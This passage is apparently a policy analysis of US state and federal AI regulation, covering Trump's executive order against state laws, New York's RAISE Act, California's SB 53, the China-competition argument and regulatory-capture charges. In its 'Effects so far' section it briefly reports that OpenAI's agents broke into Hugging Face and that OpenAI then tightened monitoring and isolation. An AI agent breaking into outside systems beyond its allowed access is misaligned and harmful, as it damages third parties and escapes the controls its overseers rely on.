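Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. In the order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to comply with, especially for startups, and would weaken the country in competing with China. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges and Congress.

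The complaint about different rules is partly valid. A developer already faces reporting deadlines of 15 days, 72 hours and, in Europe, between two and 15 days. This is easy to solve, because a company can usually follow the shortest deadline everywhere. California's law also lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Different audit requirements would be a larger burden, since a company might have to pay several auditors to examine the same controls against different standards. Amodei wants a federal law that states could add to, which would leave this problem unsolved.

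Competition with China is a stronger argument against a waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and the delays could accumulate over several generations of models. Amodei would combine his rules with tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers too, but nobody can be sure that the controls would slow them as much as the waiting periods would slow American companies.

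Some controls do not shorten the lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights from theft, and a Chinese developer that stole them could catch up at once. Better isolation of test systems may also protect a company's secrets. Concern about losing the lead is therefore a much stronger argument against waiting periods and joint pauses than against security rules, incident reports or inspections.

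David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favour it, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so these laws are poor examples of regulations that favour Anthropic over startups. The suspicion is more reasonable for future rules on licensed auditors and embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already has them and a new competitor would have to arrange them.

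Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. The accord he signed is based on the idea that each company is responsible for building its technology safely and keeping the public's trust. But the need to keep its customers' trust gives a company much less reason to protect other people than to protect those customers.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno. This makes hearings and votes on the bills more likely. Trump can still veto any bill that passes, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A developer that expects no binding law before he leaves office in January 2029 has less reason to make voluntary concessions now.

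### Effects so far

It is too early to measure whether any of these laws reduces incidents. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the best-documented incident that spread. This is weak evidence against the law, because it may have prevented other incidents.

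SB 53 may also have changed little at the largest companies. When California's legislature passed the law, it found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory and added a penalty for violations. OpenAI adopted stricter monitoring and isolation after July, following an incident of its own, and it is hard to tell how much the law influenced that change and how much embarrassment did.

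Researchers will also find it hard to compare AI developers the way Bennear compared factories in states with and without planning laws. A frontier developer that does business in California, New York and Europe is subject to all three sets of rules, which leaves few similar companies outside the rules to compare it with.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents starting in January 2027. The reports will combine the incidents and omit company names, so they may show how often developers report incidents but not which controls failed. A rising total could mean that models are causing more incidents, or only that companies have become more willing to report them.
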